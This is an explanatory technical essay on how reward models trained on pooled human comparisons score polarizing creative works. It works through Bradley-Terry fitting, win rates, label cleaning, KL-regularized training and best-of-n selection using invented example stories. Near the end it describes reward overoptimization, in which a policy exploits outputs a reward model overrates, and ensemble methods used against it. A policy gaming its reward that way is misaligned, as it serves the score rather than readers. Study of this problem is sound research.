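# Polarizing creative works and reward models trained on pooled preferences

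## Divided readers, reward models and the kinds of variance

Developers commonly train creative AI systems on human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, a program called a reward model learns from their choices to score outputs, and the developers adjust the generator until its outputs score well. Works that some people love and others hate, such as cult films and experimental fiction, fit this method poorly because each gets a single score, even though the people whose choices shaped that score may have wanted opposite things. A polarizing work has ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, while a consensus work gets about the same rating from nearly everyone.

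Ed Wood's science-fiction film *Plan 9 from Outer Space* (1959) has glaring continuity errors, and in one shot a cardboard gravestone wobbles and falls over. It became a cult film after the critic Michael Medved and his brother Harry named it the worst film ever made. *Which Movies Are The Most Polarizing?*, Stat Significant's analysis of ratings from the film site MovieLens, ranks it first by standard deviation, the usual measure of how far ratings lie from their average. Some viewers think the film is merely inept, while others find the ineptitude charming. A system trained on average approval would have to score a script like this on the same scale as a competent film that is inoffensive and forgettable. Whether the script would score higher or lower, and whether a generator trained on those scores would ever write another like it, depends on how the scores are produced.

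### From comparisons to a score

A preference comparison records a prompt, two outputs written in response to it, and which one a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator, an expert or another AI model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that comparisons are used because people often find it easier to compare two outputs than to score one, and their comparisons are more reliable than their scores.

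In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) assembled 43,827 training pairs of short stories from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to a prompt and other users vote for the ones they like. They dropped pairs with only a marginal difference in upvotes and required the more popular story to be the later one, so that its lead could not come from having been on display longer. A reward model trained on these pairs picked the more popular story in 78% of the test pairs. However, each pair records only which story got more votes, so it doesn't show whether the two stories appealed to the same readers or to entirely different ones. Fein and colleagues see no great harm in this because they assume that preferences for creative work converge, and they cite the uniform reading lists of creative-writing programs as a sign of it.

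The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a text into one number, the score *r*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common type links scores to choices by the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even. If A's score is 1 higher, A should win about 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) ranks language models on marketing briefs. Its best model has a score of 0.18 and its worst −0.27, so the best should win about 61% of comparisons between the two.

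Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from the judges' choices. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability of the judge's choice under the current scores. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen story's score is 2 higher than the rejected story's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. The program adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over tens of thousands of pairs. When 61 judges in 100 choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 0.45.

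But a 61 to 39 result could mean either that 61 people firmly prefer A and 39 just as firmly prefer B, or that all 100 are nearly indifferent and each would pick A about six times in ten. The formula gives the same gap in both cases. More generally, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the distance between two scores.

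*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what must be true of annotators for the Bradley-Terry formula to describe their choices. Every output must have one fixed value, and each annotator must add a personal bias to that value and pick the output with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's biases toward two outputs must follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, which must be the same for every pair. Under these assumptions, a reader's love of a strange story counts as a deviation from the story's true value. Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, and its classical use is to rank players or teams by their match results, where it is reasonable to assume that each competitor has one underlying strength.

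The analogy with sport also fails because reward models usually have far less data about each item. Sun and colleagues contrast a public ranking of 130 chatbots, based on more than 1.7 million comparisons, with the usual situation in reward modeling, where each output is compared with another only once. Even a story that would sharply divide its readers may therefore enter the data with a single judgment, which cannot show disagreement. The reward model has to estimate the story's score from its resemblance to other stories.

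A pooled Bradley-Terry model is a reward model that gives each output one score, fitted to comparisons from many people without regard to who made them. Pooling resembles an older election method, the Borda count. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, describes this method, in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. When the candidates are creative works, averaging a work's points over voters and rivals gives its win rate, which is the average probability that it is preferred to the other works it is compared with.

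### Training a generator on the score

In this field the generating model goes by the name of policy. Developers give the policy a prompt, let it write, score the result with the reward model, and change the policy's internal settings so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Repeated many times, this pushes the policy toward the following goal, where π is the policy, π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage, *x* is a prompt and *y* an output:

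$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of what the policy writes. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves less room to raise the score.

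*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the three steps of the early standard recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The developers first teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, using roughly 10,000 examples. They then fit a reward model to comparisons of its outputs on 33,000 prompts, and finally train the instruction-following model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts. Leading models now go through many more rounds, and some methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. In the three-step version, no reader takes part in the last stage, so readers' judgments affect the policy only through *r*.

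### Four things called variance

In the literature on preferences, "variance" and "uncertainty" refer to several largely unrelated conditions. Only one of them, lasting disagreement among readers, makes a work polarizing.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a notation for that disagreement. It writes annotator *i*'s own view of item *j* as μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is the view the population shares and δ_ij is the annotator's stable departure from it. In the paper's example, one annotator finds the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive on both occasions and another finds it harmless on both, so they disagree even though each is consistent. For a film like *Plan 9*, δ_ij would be large and positive for one group of viewers and large and negative for another.

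Ratings also vary because one reader's marks are noisy. A tired or distracted annotator may call a remark harmless one day and offensive the next. Chew and colleagues use one term for this occasional inconsistency and another for habits that run across all items. Such habits matter for ratings too, because a severe reader who takes two points off every book widens the spread of each book's marks without being especially hostile to any of them.

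Separating taste from noise requires repeated measurement, which preference datasets seldom include. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, participants rated artworks and faces in two sessions. A liking that one person holds both times, and others do not share, shows up as private taste. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* applies similar reasoning to voices. The correlation between a person's first and second ratings averaged only 0.49, so the ratings were noisy. Yet private taste made up between 59% and 75% of the variance that was stable over time and that the analysis could explain, depending on the style of singing or speech.

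How much people agree in their ratings depends heavily on what they are judging. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites figures for how well one person's ratings match the average of everyone else's: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. The low figure for artworks is hard to reconcile with the idea that creative preferences simply converge, although results for pictures and voices may not apply to short stories, and agreement may well be higher among creative-writing teachers than among readers at large.

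In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) attempt the separation without a second session. Their statistical model uses information about annotators' backgrounds to discard noisy labels while keeping disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than ordinary aggregation did. The method depends on this information lining up with the disagreement, and the taste for a cult film may not follow any category a survey would record.

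A reward model's scores can also be uncertain because it lacks data. A model trained on few experimental novels will score the next one unreliably, even if readers agree about it. Researchers often estimate this uncertainty by training several copies of a network and measuring how much their outputs differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does this, and separately computes the spread among human annotations. It then uses both to adjust an action's value according to confidence. This is sensible when annotators disagree because the task is unclear. Applied to fiction, the same rule would treat a story that some readers love and others hate as if something about it were still unknown.

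The last condition is project uncertainty, which concerns works that nobody has seen yet. A studio weighing a script may think the film is equally likely to be rated 3 or 9. If every viewer gives the finished film a 9, the uncertainty is gone, and at no point did viewers disagree. A film can also divide viewers in a predictable way. A cinema that has shown *Plan 9* at midnight for years has a fair idea of how the audience will divide.

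One way to tell these kinds of variance apart is by what reduces them. Averaging a reader's repeated ratings reduces the noise, more training data reduces the reward model's uncertainty, and release settles most of the doubt about a project. None of these removes the variance that comes from readers wanting different things from a film.

### A wide spread without two camps

Rating dispersion, the spread of one work's ratings across people, is therefore a mixture. Even with the noise removed, it indicates little about the shape of the distribution. Suppose that out of 100 readers, ten give a novel a 1, ten give it a 2, and so on up to ten who give it a 10. The standard deviation is 2.87, which is high for a ten-point scale, but the readers don't form camps, since their ratings are spread evenly across the scale. The maximum standard deviation is 4.5, which requires half the ratings to be 1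 and half to be 10. A standard deviation well below 4.5 can't show whether readers fall into two groups, so *Plan 9*'s place at the top of a ranking by standard deviation doesn't by itself prove that its raters do.

A personal blog post, *What is the Most Divisive Film?*, uses data from the film site Letterboxd. *Love on a Leash* has the highest rating variance there, but the post's candidates for the most divisive film are *Salò*, *Triumph of the Will* and *Wavelength*. A blog post is weak evidence, though it illustrates that the film with the highest variance need not be the most divisive.

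The difference also matters for reward models that try to represent disagreement. Fang and colleagues replace the single score for each output with a mean and a standard deviation, describing a bell curve. They also add labels showing whether an output meets a low threshold and a high one, because comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of these numbers. Doubling every mean and standard deviation would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. A bell curve holds more information than one score, but however wide it is, it has only one peak, in the middle, where the fewest readers of a polarizing work fall.

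### Safe, Split and Shock

An invented example makes these distinctions easier to handle. One hundred readers rate three stories from 1 to 10.

| Story | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 from all 100 readers | 6.00 | 0 |
| Split | 10 from 40 readers, 4 from 60 | 6.40 | 2.94 |
| Shock | 10 from 15 readers, 1 from 85 | 2.35 | 3.21 |

No reader loves both Split and Shock, so the hundred readers fall into three groups: 40 give Split a 10 and Shock a 1, 15 give Split a 4 and Shock a 10, and 45 give Split a 4 and Shock a 1. Readers who dislike Split do so only mildly, while those who dislike Shock give it the lowest possible score.

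A reader who returned to a story would give it the same rating, all three stories are already out, and the ratings in the table are exact, not estimates. All the variance in the table therefore comes from differences in taste. When a reader compares two of the stories, he or she picks the one he or she rated higher.

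## What a pooled Bradley-Terry model learns about a work that splits its readers

In the invented example, a hundred readers choose between Split and Safe. The 40 who rated Split 10 pick it, and the 60 who rated it 4 pick Safe. Split loses 60 to 40, although its mean rating is higher, at 6.40 against 6.00. A pooled Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices puts Split's score 0.41 below Safe's, because ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. More or better data would not help, because every reader has already voted without error and the model does not estimate the mean rating.

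This happens because a choice shows which work a reader prefers but not how strongly. If Split's 40 admirers had rated it 7 instead of 10, its mean would drop to 5.20, but they would still choose it over Safe and the fitted gap would still be −0.41. Ratings preserve this difference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a model fitted to ratings by least squares learns each work's mean rating. Such a model would place Split above Safe.

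Shock makes the fit less exact. Its 15 admirers prefer it to both other stories and the remaining 85 readers prefer either of the others to it. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for Shock, 1.58 for Split and 1.90 for Safe, which lead to these predictions:

| Pair | Readers' actual choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Safe over Split | 60% | 58% |
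| Safe over Shock | 85% | 87% |
| Split over Shock | 85% | 83% |

The choices put Safe and Split equally far above Shock, yet they also put Safe above Split. No three scores can satisfy both conditions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the fitted scores minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual shares and the model's predictions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If annotators seldom saw Shock, the gap between Safe and Split would return toward 0.41.

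*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted scores as the preferences of a "mythical" representative user. In this example, that user ranks the stories in the same order as the 45 readers who love neither Split nor Shock.

### Why scores follow the win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's input. In pooled data, the reader's identity is hidden context. Their main theorem is that the scores of a Bradley-Terry model trained under hidden context rank works by win rate, also called Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, random pairs in which every work is equally likely to appear, and a model that can give any work any score.

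The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the wins the model predicts for a work, added up over its rivals, equal the wins it actually had. Otherwise, raising or lowering the work's score would reduce the training penalty. In the table, Safe's predicted percentages add up to 58 + 87 = 145, and its actual ones to 60 + 85 = 145. Split's predicted percentages add up to 42 + 83 = 125, and its actual ones to 40 + 85 = 125.

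If work A has a higher win rate than work B, the model must give A a higher score. A work's predicted chance of beating any rival rises with its score, so A's predicted total of wins can exceed B's only if A's score is higher. Predicted totals equal actual totals, and A won more often than B, so A's score must be higher. In practice, the fit may also need a small penalty on large scores, because the score of a work that won every comparison would otherwise grow without limit. This penalty does not change the ranking.

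Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking works by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by mean rating if readers' departures from a work's mean follow the same distribution for every work and are independent from one work to the next, and if a mild technical condition holds. The distribution need not be the logistic curve that the Bradley-Terry formula implies. A pool of films that all divided viewers to the same degree could satisfy these conditions, but a pool that mixes polarizing and consensus works cannot, because the departures differ in size. Every reader's rating of Safe equals its mean, while ratings of Split are either 3.6 above its mean or 2.4 below.

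The same paper also shows that a work's win rate equals its average percentile across readers, where a reader's percentile for the work is the share of all the works that the reader rates below it, with ties counting half. If one reader's ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, raising a work from 5 to 7 lifts it 34 points, from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Raising it from 7 to 9 adds only 14 points, because fewer works are rated in that range. Likewise, dropping it from 3 to 1 lowers it by 14 points. The win rate therefore discounts very high and very low ratings, and a polarizing work receives many of both.

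### The double-or-nothing test

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data. Each alternative is a number between 0 and 1. Alternatives below 0.8 are worth their own number to everyone. Those at 0.8 or above are worth either double their number or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. An alternative at 0.9 is worth 1.8 or 0, so its average value is still 0.9. They present the hidden variable as a stand-in for irrationality or anything else the model cannot observe, but it can equally well represent two halves of a readership.

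On that reading, half of the readers prefer the polarizing alternative worth 0.9 on average to every consensus alternative and to the polarizing ones below it. The other half consider every polarizing alternative worthless and prefer any consensus alternative, so its overall win rate is 0.50. A consensus alternative worth 0.4 has the same win rate, since it beats the 40% of alternatives below it and wins half the time against the 20% that are polarizing. A pooled model therefore gives both the same score, despite their average values of 0.9 and 0.4.

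Even the best polarizing alternative, worth 1.0 on average, scores no higher than a consensus alternative worth 0.45. Consensus alternatives worth between 0.45 and 0.8 outrank every polarizing one, and those just below 0.8 score highest. When the researchers trained a model on such comparisons, its scores closely followed the win rate and departed from the average value. A variant that outputs a distribution of scores for each alternative correctly showed a wide spread for alternatives worth more than 0.8 on average. The test confirms the mathematics in a setting built to bring out the discrepancy, so it does not show how large the discrepancy is for real stories.

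### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover the ranking by mean from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof compares two imaginary populations in which everyone values work A at 0. In the first, half the people value work B at 3 and half at −1, so B's mean is 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its mean is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so they produce identical data. Any method must therefore rank the works the same way for both populations, which is wrong for one of them.

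The paper's appendix gives another example. Suppose one reader ranks three works B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, so both put A second. Now suppose they rank them A, B, C and C, B, A instead, so one puts A first and the other puts it last. In both cases the readers split one to one on every pair of works, so pooled comparisons don't show whether nobody minds A or one reader loves it and the other hates it. The paper uses this to show that, among voting rules that give points for places in a ranking, the Borda count is essentially the only one that developers can compute from pooled comparisons. To compute a rule with a bonus for first places, which would favor cult works, they would need to know which choices came from the same reader.

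The readers in these proofs always choose the work they value more. Real readers are less consistent, and their inconsistency can reveal how strong their preferences are, because someone with a slight preference will sometimes choose the other work. This helps little when the data come from many unidentified people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the impossibility to readers who choose with some randomness. In its argument, a shrinking group of readers has ever stronger preferences while everyone else is indifferent. The mean can stay the same, but the pooled choices approach an even split.

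Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can reduce average satisfaction. Suppose readers value works between 0 and 1, and a reader picks a work worth 1 over a work worth 0 99.3% of the time. If each reader supplies one comparison, their bound implies that every method has a worst case in which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average. The bound gets worse as readers become more decisive, because decisive readers choose the same way whether their preference is slight or strong. For very decisive readers, the worst case under the win-rate rule is at least about twice as bad as the best that any method can guarantee. Typical losses may be far smaller than these worst cases.

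One remedy is to measure how strong people's preferences are. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, and gathered more than 25,000 judgments. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, and the labelers reported that each judgment took only 6 to 10% longer. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the paper's theory concerns how one developer should weigh improvements on different prompts. It does not cover how to weigh one reader's enthusiasm against another's disgust.

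Another remedy is to record who is choosing. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which every type of reader judges every pair, and train only on the pairs where all types agree. This can recover the average preference across types even for polarizing works, because readers who dislike a work still choose it occasionally, though less often the more they dislike it. The ratio of unanimous choices for one work to unanimous choices for the other therefore depends on the sum of the types' strengths of preference.

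The researchers tried this on chatbot conversations with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled choices matched the true average preference in 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on choices the users agreed on did so in 93.9%, so pooling did limited damage in that setting. The method also needs readers who waver. The admirers and critics of Split never waver, so they would never agree on a choice between Split and Safe, and the comparison would drop out of the training data.

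### How rivals change the ranking

A work's win rate depends on the other works in the pool. Suppose the invented example gains a fourth story that all 100 readers rate 7. Everyone prefers it to Safe, but Split's 40 admirers still prefer Split. Safe's win rate falls to 0.48 and Split's to 0.55, so the model now scores Split above Safe, although no reader has changed a rating. In voting theory, the Borda count violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that a third candidate not affect the order of two others.

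The effect can also work against a polarizing work. Suppose all readers rank ten consensus works in the same order, but 60% put an eleventh, polarizing work first and 40% put it last. The polarizing work beats each of the others 60 to 40, so its win rate is 0.60. The best consensus work always beats the other nine and wins 40% of its comparisons with the polarizing work, for a win rate of (9 + 0.4)/10 = 0.94. The next three have win rates of 0.84, 0.74 and 0.64. Four works therefore rank above the one that most readers like best.

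If readers choose among the ten consensus works by coin flip, each of those works has a win rate of (4.5 + 0.4)/10 = 0.49, and the polarizing work comes first. The polarizing work's own results are the same in both cases, so its rank depends on whether readers agree about the order of its rivals. When they do, the best rivals always beat the worst, which the polarizing work cannot do. Adding rivals doesn't change the proportion that rank above it, so with 100 consensus works in an agreed order, 40 would rank higher.

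*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a smaller example with the same pattern. Three of five people rank blue first, red second and green last, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Blue is most people's first choice, but red wins under the Borda count, with 7 points to blue's 6.

Even when most readers prefer the work with the higher mean value in every comparison, the Borda count can rank the works differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a work that 60% of people value at 10 and the rest at 0. Its first rival is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the others, and its second rival is valued at 2 by everyone. The polarizing work has the highest mean, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer it to each rival. But its Borda count is 0.57, below the first rival's 0.60, because 90% of people prefer the first rival to the second. These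 figures follow the paper in counting each work as tying with itself.

Choosing the work that wins a majority in every pairing would select the polarizing work in all of these cases. It would not help Split against Safe, because most readers prefer Safe. A polarizing work can lose either because comparisons don't record how strongly readers feel or because the model averages over rivals. A different rule for the same comparisons could fix only the second problem.

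Training without a separate reward model, as in the popular method of direct preference optimization (DPO), doesn't avoid this dependence on rivals. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, the higher an output's win rate against the alternatives the developers sampled, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model. In one of their examples, two equally large groups judge three responses. The first group values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest mean. When the third response's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, DPO switches from favoring the second response to favoring the first, even with unlimited data.

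In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. DPO favors medium length, which has the lowest mean. The margin is very thin, with win rates of about 0.502 and 0.499, so the example proves that the rule can promote a mediocre compromise, but not that it does so strongly. In a simulation with three groups whose tastes lay at different points along a line, the DPO policy favored the middle, whereas the policy with the best average favored two points on either side of it.

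To see how often sampling matters outside such examples, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer for 136. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to cause the change. The ranking was stable for the remaining questions, and answers to opinion polls are a rough substitute for stories. Still, developers seldom choose comparison pairs with such effects in mind, and *Aggregation* warns that annotation pipelines may oversample certain kinds of output, such as longer or more controversial ones.

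### The case for counting wins

An advantage of the win rate over the mean is that it limits how much any reader can affect the result. Suppose readers state how much they value a story on a scale with no upper limit. If 95 readers value a story at 5 and five claim to value it at 1,000, its mean is 54.75, far above that of a story everyone values at 6, but its win rate against that story is 5%. Siththaranjan and colleagues make this point themselves and caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

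This defense is weaker for ratings from 1 to 10, since the scale already limits how extreme a rating can be. If the five enthusiasts can give at most a 10, the story's mean is only 5.25, and it loses under either rule. But with the win rate, developers also don't have to assume that one reader's 10 means the same as another's. A harsh reader who takes two points off every book still makes the same choices. The win rate also roughly reflects how strongly readers prefer one work to another, because a reader who places nine works between two others gives the higher one a much larger advantage than a reader who ranks them next to each other.

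Because of this limit, a majority with mild preferences outweighs a minority with strong ones, whether or not the minority's feelings deserve attention. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer one response and 10% find it offensive. The mean reward across users is higher for the other response, but DPO favors the offensive one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on these users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users and badly hurts the students who need it. The same arithmetic applies to a strange story that a tenth of readers would love, though leaving it out is less serious than the harm in either example.

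The rule also doesn't stop a determined group from influencing the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. With the original three stories, Split's 40 admirers could falsely claim to prefer Shock to Safe. Safe would then beat Shock in only 45 comparisons out of 100, its win rate would fall from 0.725 to 0.525, and Split would come first with 0.625.

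## How training on the learned score removes divisive works

In the invented example, readers prefer Safe to Split by 60 to 40. A generator that copied those proportions would still write Split often. But several ordinary training steps widen the margin, and together they can make Split almost disappear. The first is label cleaning, which developers do before they train the reward model.

### Cleaning the labels

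Suppose three raters judge each pair, each with a 60% chance of preferring Safe, and the developers keep only the pairs on which all three agree. This is a simple version of the agreement filter used for the image reward model HPSv3. All three raters pick Safe in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases and Split in 0.4³ = 6.4%, so the developers keep 28% of the pairs, and 77% of those favor Safe. A milder rule keeps every pair and records the majority's choice, which is Safe 65% of the time. With five raters the majority picks Safe 68% of the time, and with 101 about 98%, so collecting more judgments per pair leaves fewer labels that reflect the minority's preference.

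The filter also leaves the reward model with fewer comparisons involving divisive works, and the remaining ones are more lopsided. It discards 72% of the pairs of Split and Safe. If every reader rates one story 6 and another 7, however, the raters always agree, so the filter always keeps the pair.

The same arithmetic supports cleaning when disagreement is error. If Safe were the better story and hurried raters misjudged it 40% of the time, the unanimity rule would raise the share of correct labels from 60% to 77%. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, accept that giving the majority extra weight can usefully remove noise. They note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in a widely used chatbot dataset, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random.

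The votes alone cannot show which case applies. Cleaning is reasonable when the question has a right answer, such as whether a story follows its prompt, or when raters contradict themselves on a second reading. If the raters would stand by their choices, cleaning discards the only evidence that some people admire Split.

### The policy that scores best

The next step is to train the policy. For a single prompt, the training goal given earlier, with its Kullback-Leibler penalty of size β, is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximize

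$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another must bring no gain, so the derivative with respect to π(y) has to be the same for every output:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}$$

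Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of its score. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive from this that the odds between two outputs are their starting odds multiplied by e^(score gap/β).

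Safe's lead of 0.41 is the logarithm of 1.5. If the starting model writes both stories equally often, the final odds in favor of Safe are therefore 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 1 they stay at 1.5 to 1, matching the readers' votes. With β = 0.1 they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and Split's share falls from half of the outputs to less than 2%. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so 0.1 is at the gentle end. Label cleaning makes the result far more extreme, because the policy amplifies a gap that was already inflated:

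| Labels used to fit the scores | Labels favoring Safe | Score gap | Odds of Safe at β = 1 | Odds of Safe at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair | 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 0.61 | 1.8 to 1 | about 450 to 1 |
| Only unanimous pairs | 77% | 1.22 | 3.4 to 1 | about 190,000 to 1 |

What matters is the size of the gap relative to β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

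A better reward model would not solve this, because the exponential nearly excludes whichever work scores lower, even when the gap is small. If the scores were mean ratings, Split would lead by 0.4, and at β = 0.1 the policy would favor it by about 55 to 1. Safe would then nearly vanish, although 60 readers in 100 prefer it.

The result also depends on the starting odds. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two outputs with equal scores keep their original odds relative to each other at any β. If the starting model writes 99 conventional stories for every experimental one, and the reward model scores them equally, the ratio is still 99 to 1 after training. The experimental story becomes relatively more likely only if it scores higher, and a pooled model seldom gives a higher score to a work that most readers dislike.

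Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues argue that it does, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The formula supports the second account, since without the penalty the policy would write only Safe. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty both keeps outputs varied and keeps the policy close to the starting model, so a developer who raises β to preserve Split also gives up some of the improvement that training was meant to bring.

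These figures describe the best possible policy, which actual training may not reach. Stopping early leaves more of the original variety, but a network that cannot represent the ideal mixture may end up narrower than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies outputs that are either valid or invalid, shows that as β shrinks, any advantage in average reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. A policy that drops a rare kind of output altogether can then beat one that keeps it and makes slightly more mistakes.

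Policy entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a model's choices are, can also miss this loss of diversity. In the image generators studied in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026), the pictures became visibly less diverse during training while policy entropy stayed constant, because it depended only on the amount of random noise added at each step of generation.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

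Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n drafts and the user receives the one with the highest score. If each draft is equally likely to be Safe or Split, the user receives Split only when all n drafts are Split. The chance of this is 1 in 4 with two drafts, about 6% with four and about 0.1% with ten. If the policy writes Split only one time in ten, the chance with four drafts is 1 in 10,000.

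Selection uses only the order of the scores, so the size of Safe's lead makes no difference. A story that loses 51 to 49 disappears as fast as one that loses 99 to 1. In policy training, by contrast, a 51 to 49 loss at β = 0.1 produces odds of only about 1.5 to 1 in Safe's favor.

### Subtracting disagreement between reward models

A policy trained hard against a reward model tends to find outputs that the model overrates. Its score keeps rising while the real quality of its work falls, a problem known as overoptimization. One early remedy was to train several reward models and distrust any output on which they disagreed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two such rules. One takes the lowest score in the ensemble. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance among the k models:

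$$R(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} r_i(y) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(r_i(y)\big)$$

They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human readers and treated its scores as the truth. They trained ensembles of five smaller models on its choices. Both rules prevented overoptimization in best-of-n selection, even with up to 12,500 drafts. In policy training, both rules also needed a small Kullback-Leibler penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

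Disagreement between copies of a model reflects missing data, not divided taste. All five models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the data. Given enough comparisons of Split and Safe, all five would score Split 0.41 below Safe. The variance across models would then be close to zero, so the penalty would not reflect the division among readers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the variance as uncertainty in the estimated reward and aims to measure it with less computation than training a whole ensemble.

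Coste and colleagues mislabeled 25% of the pairs to allow for human disagreement. But the gold model defines the right answer, so every mislabeled pair is an error. The good results show that the method works despite labeling errors. They aren't evidence about works that divide readers, because the simulated population had only one taste.

The penalty can still fall on divisive works indirectly. Experimental fiction is scarce in most training data, so models that agree about ordinary stories may disagree about an experimental one. More comparisons of experimental fiction would remove this part of the penalty.

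Disagreement between models would directly measure differences in taste if each model learned from a different group of readers. Suppose one model predicts the ratings of Split's admirers and another those of its critics. They give Split 10 and 4, and both give Safe 6. Split has the higher average, 7, but its variance is 9. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n selection, Split's adjusted score is 7 − 0.5 × 9 = 2.5. The lowest-score rule gives it 4. Safe scores 6 under both rules, so it wins under both. In this case, more data would not help Split.

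*GARDO* (2025), a later method for image generators, applies the Kullback-Leibler penalty only to the samples with the most uncertain scores. Penalizing about 10% of samples was enough to stop the generator from exploiting the reward model. If unusual pictures are among that 10%, the penalty keeps their probability near its starting value, so they are less likely either to vanish or to become common.

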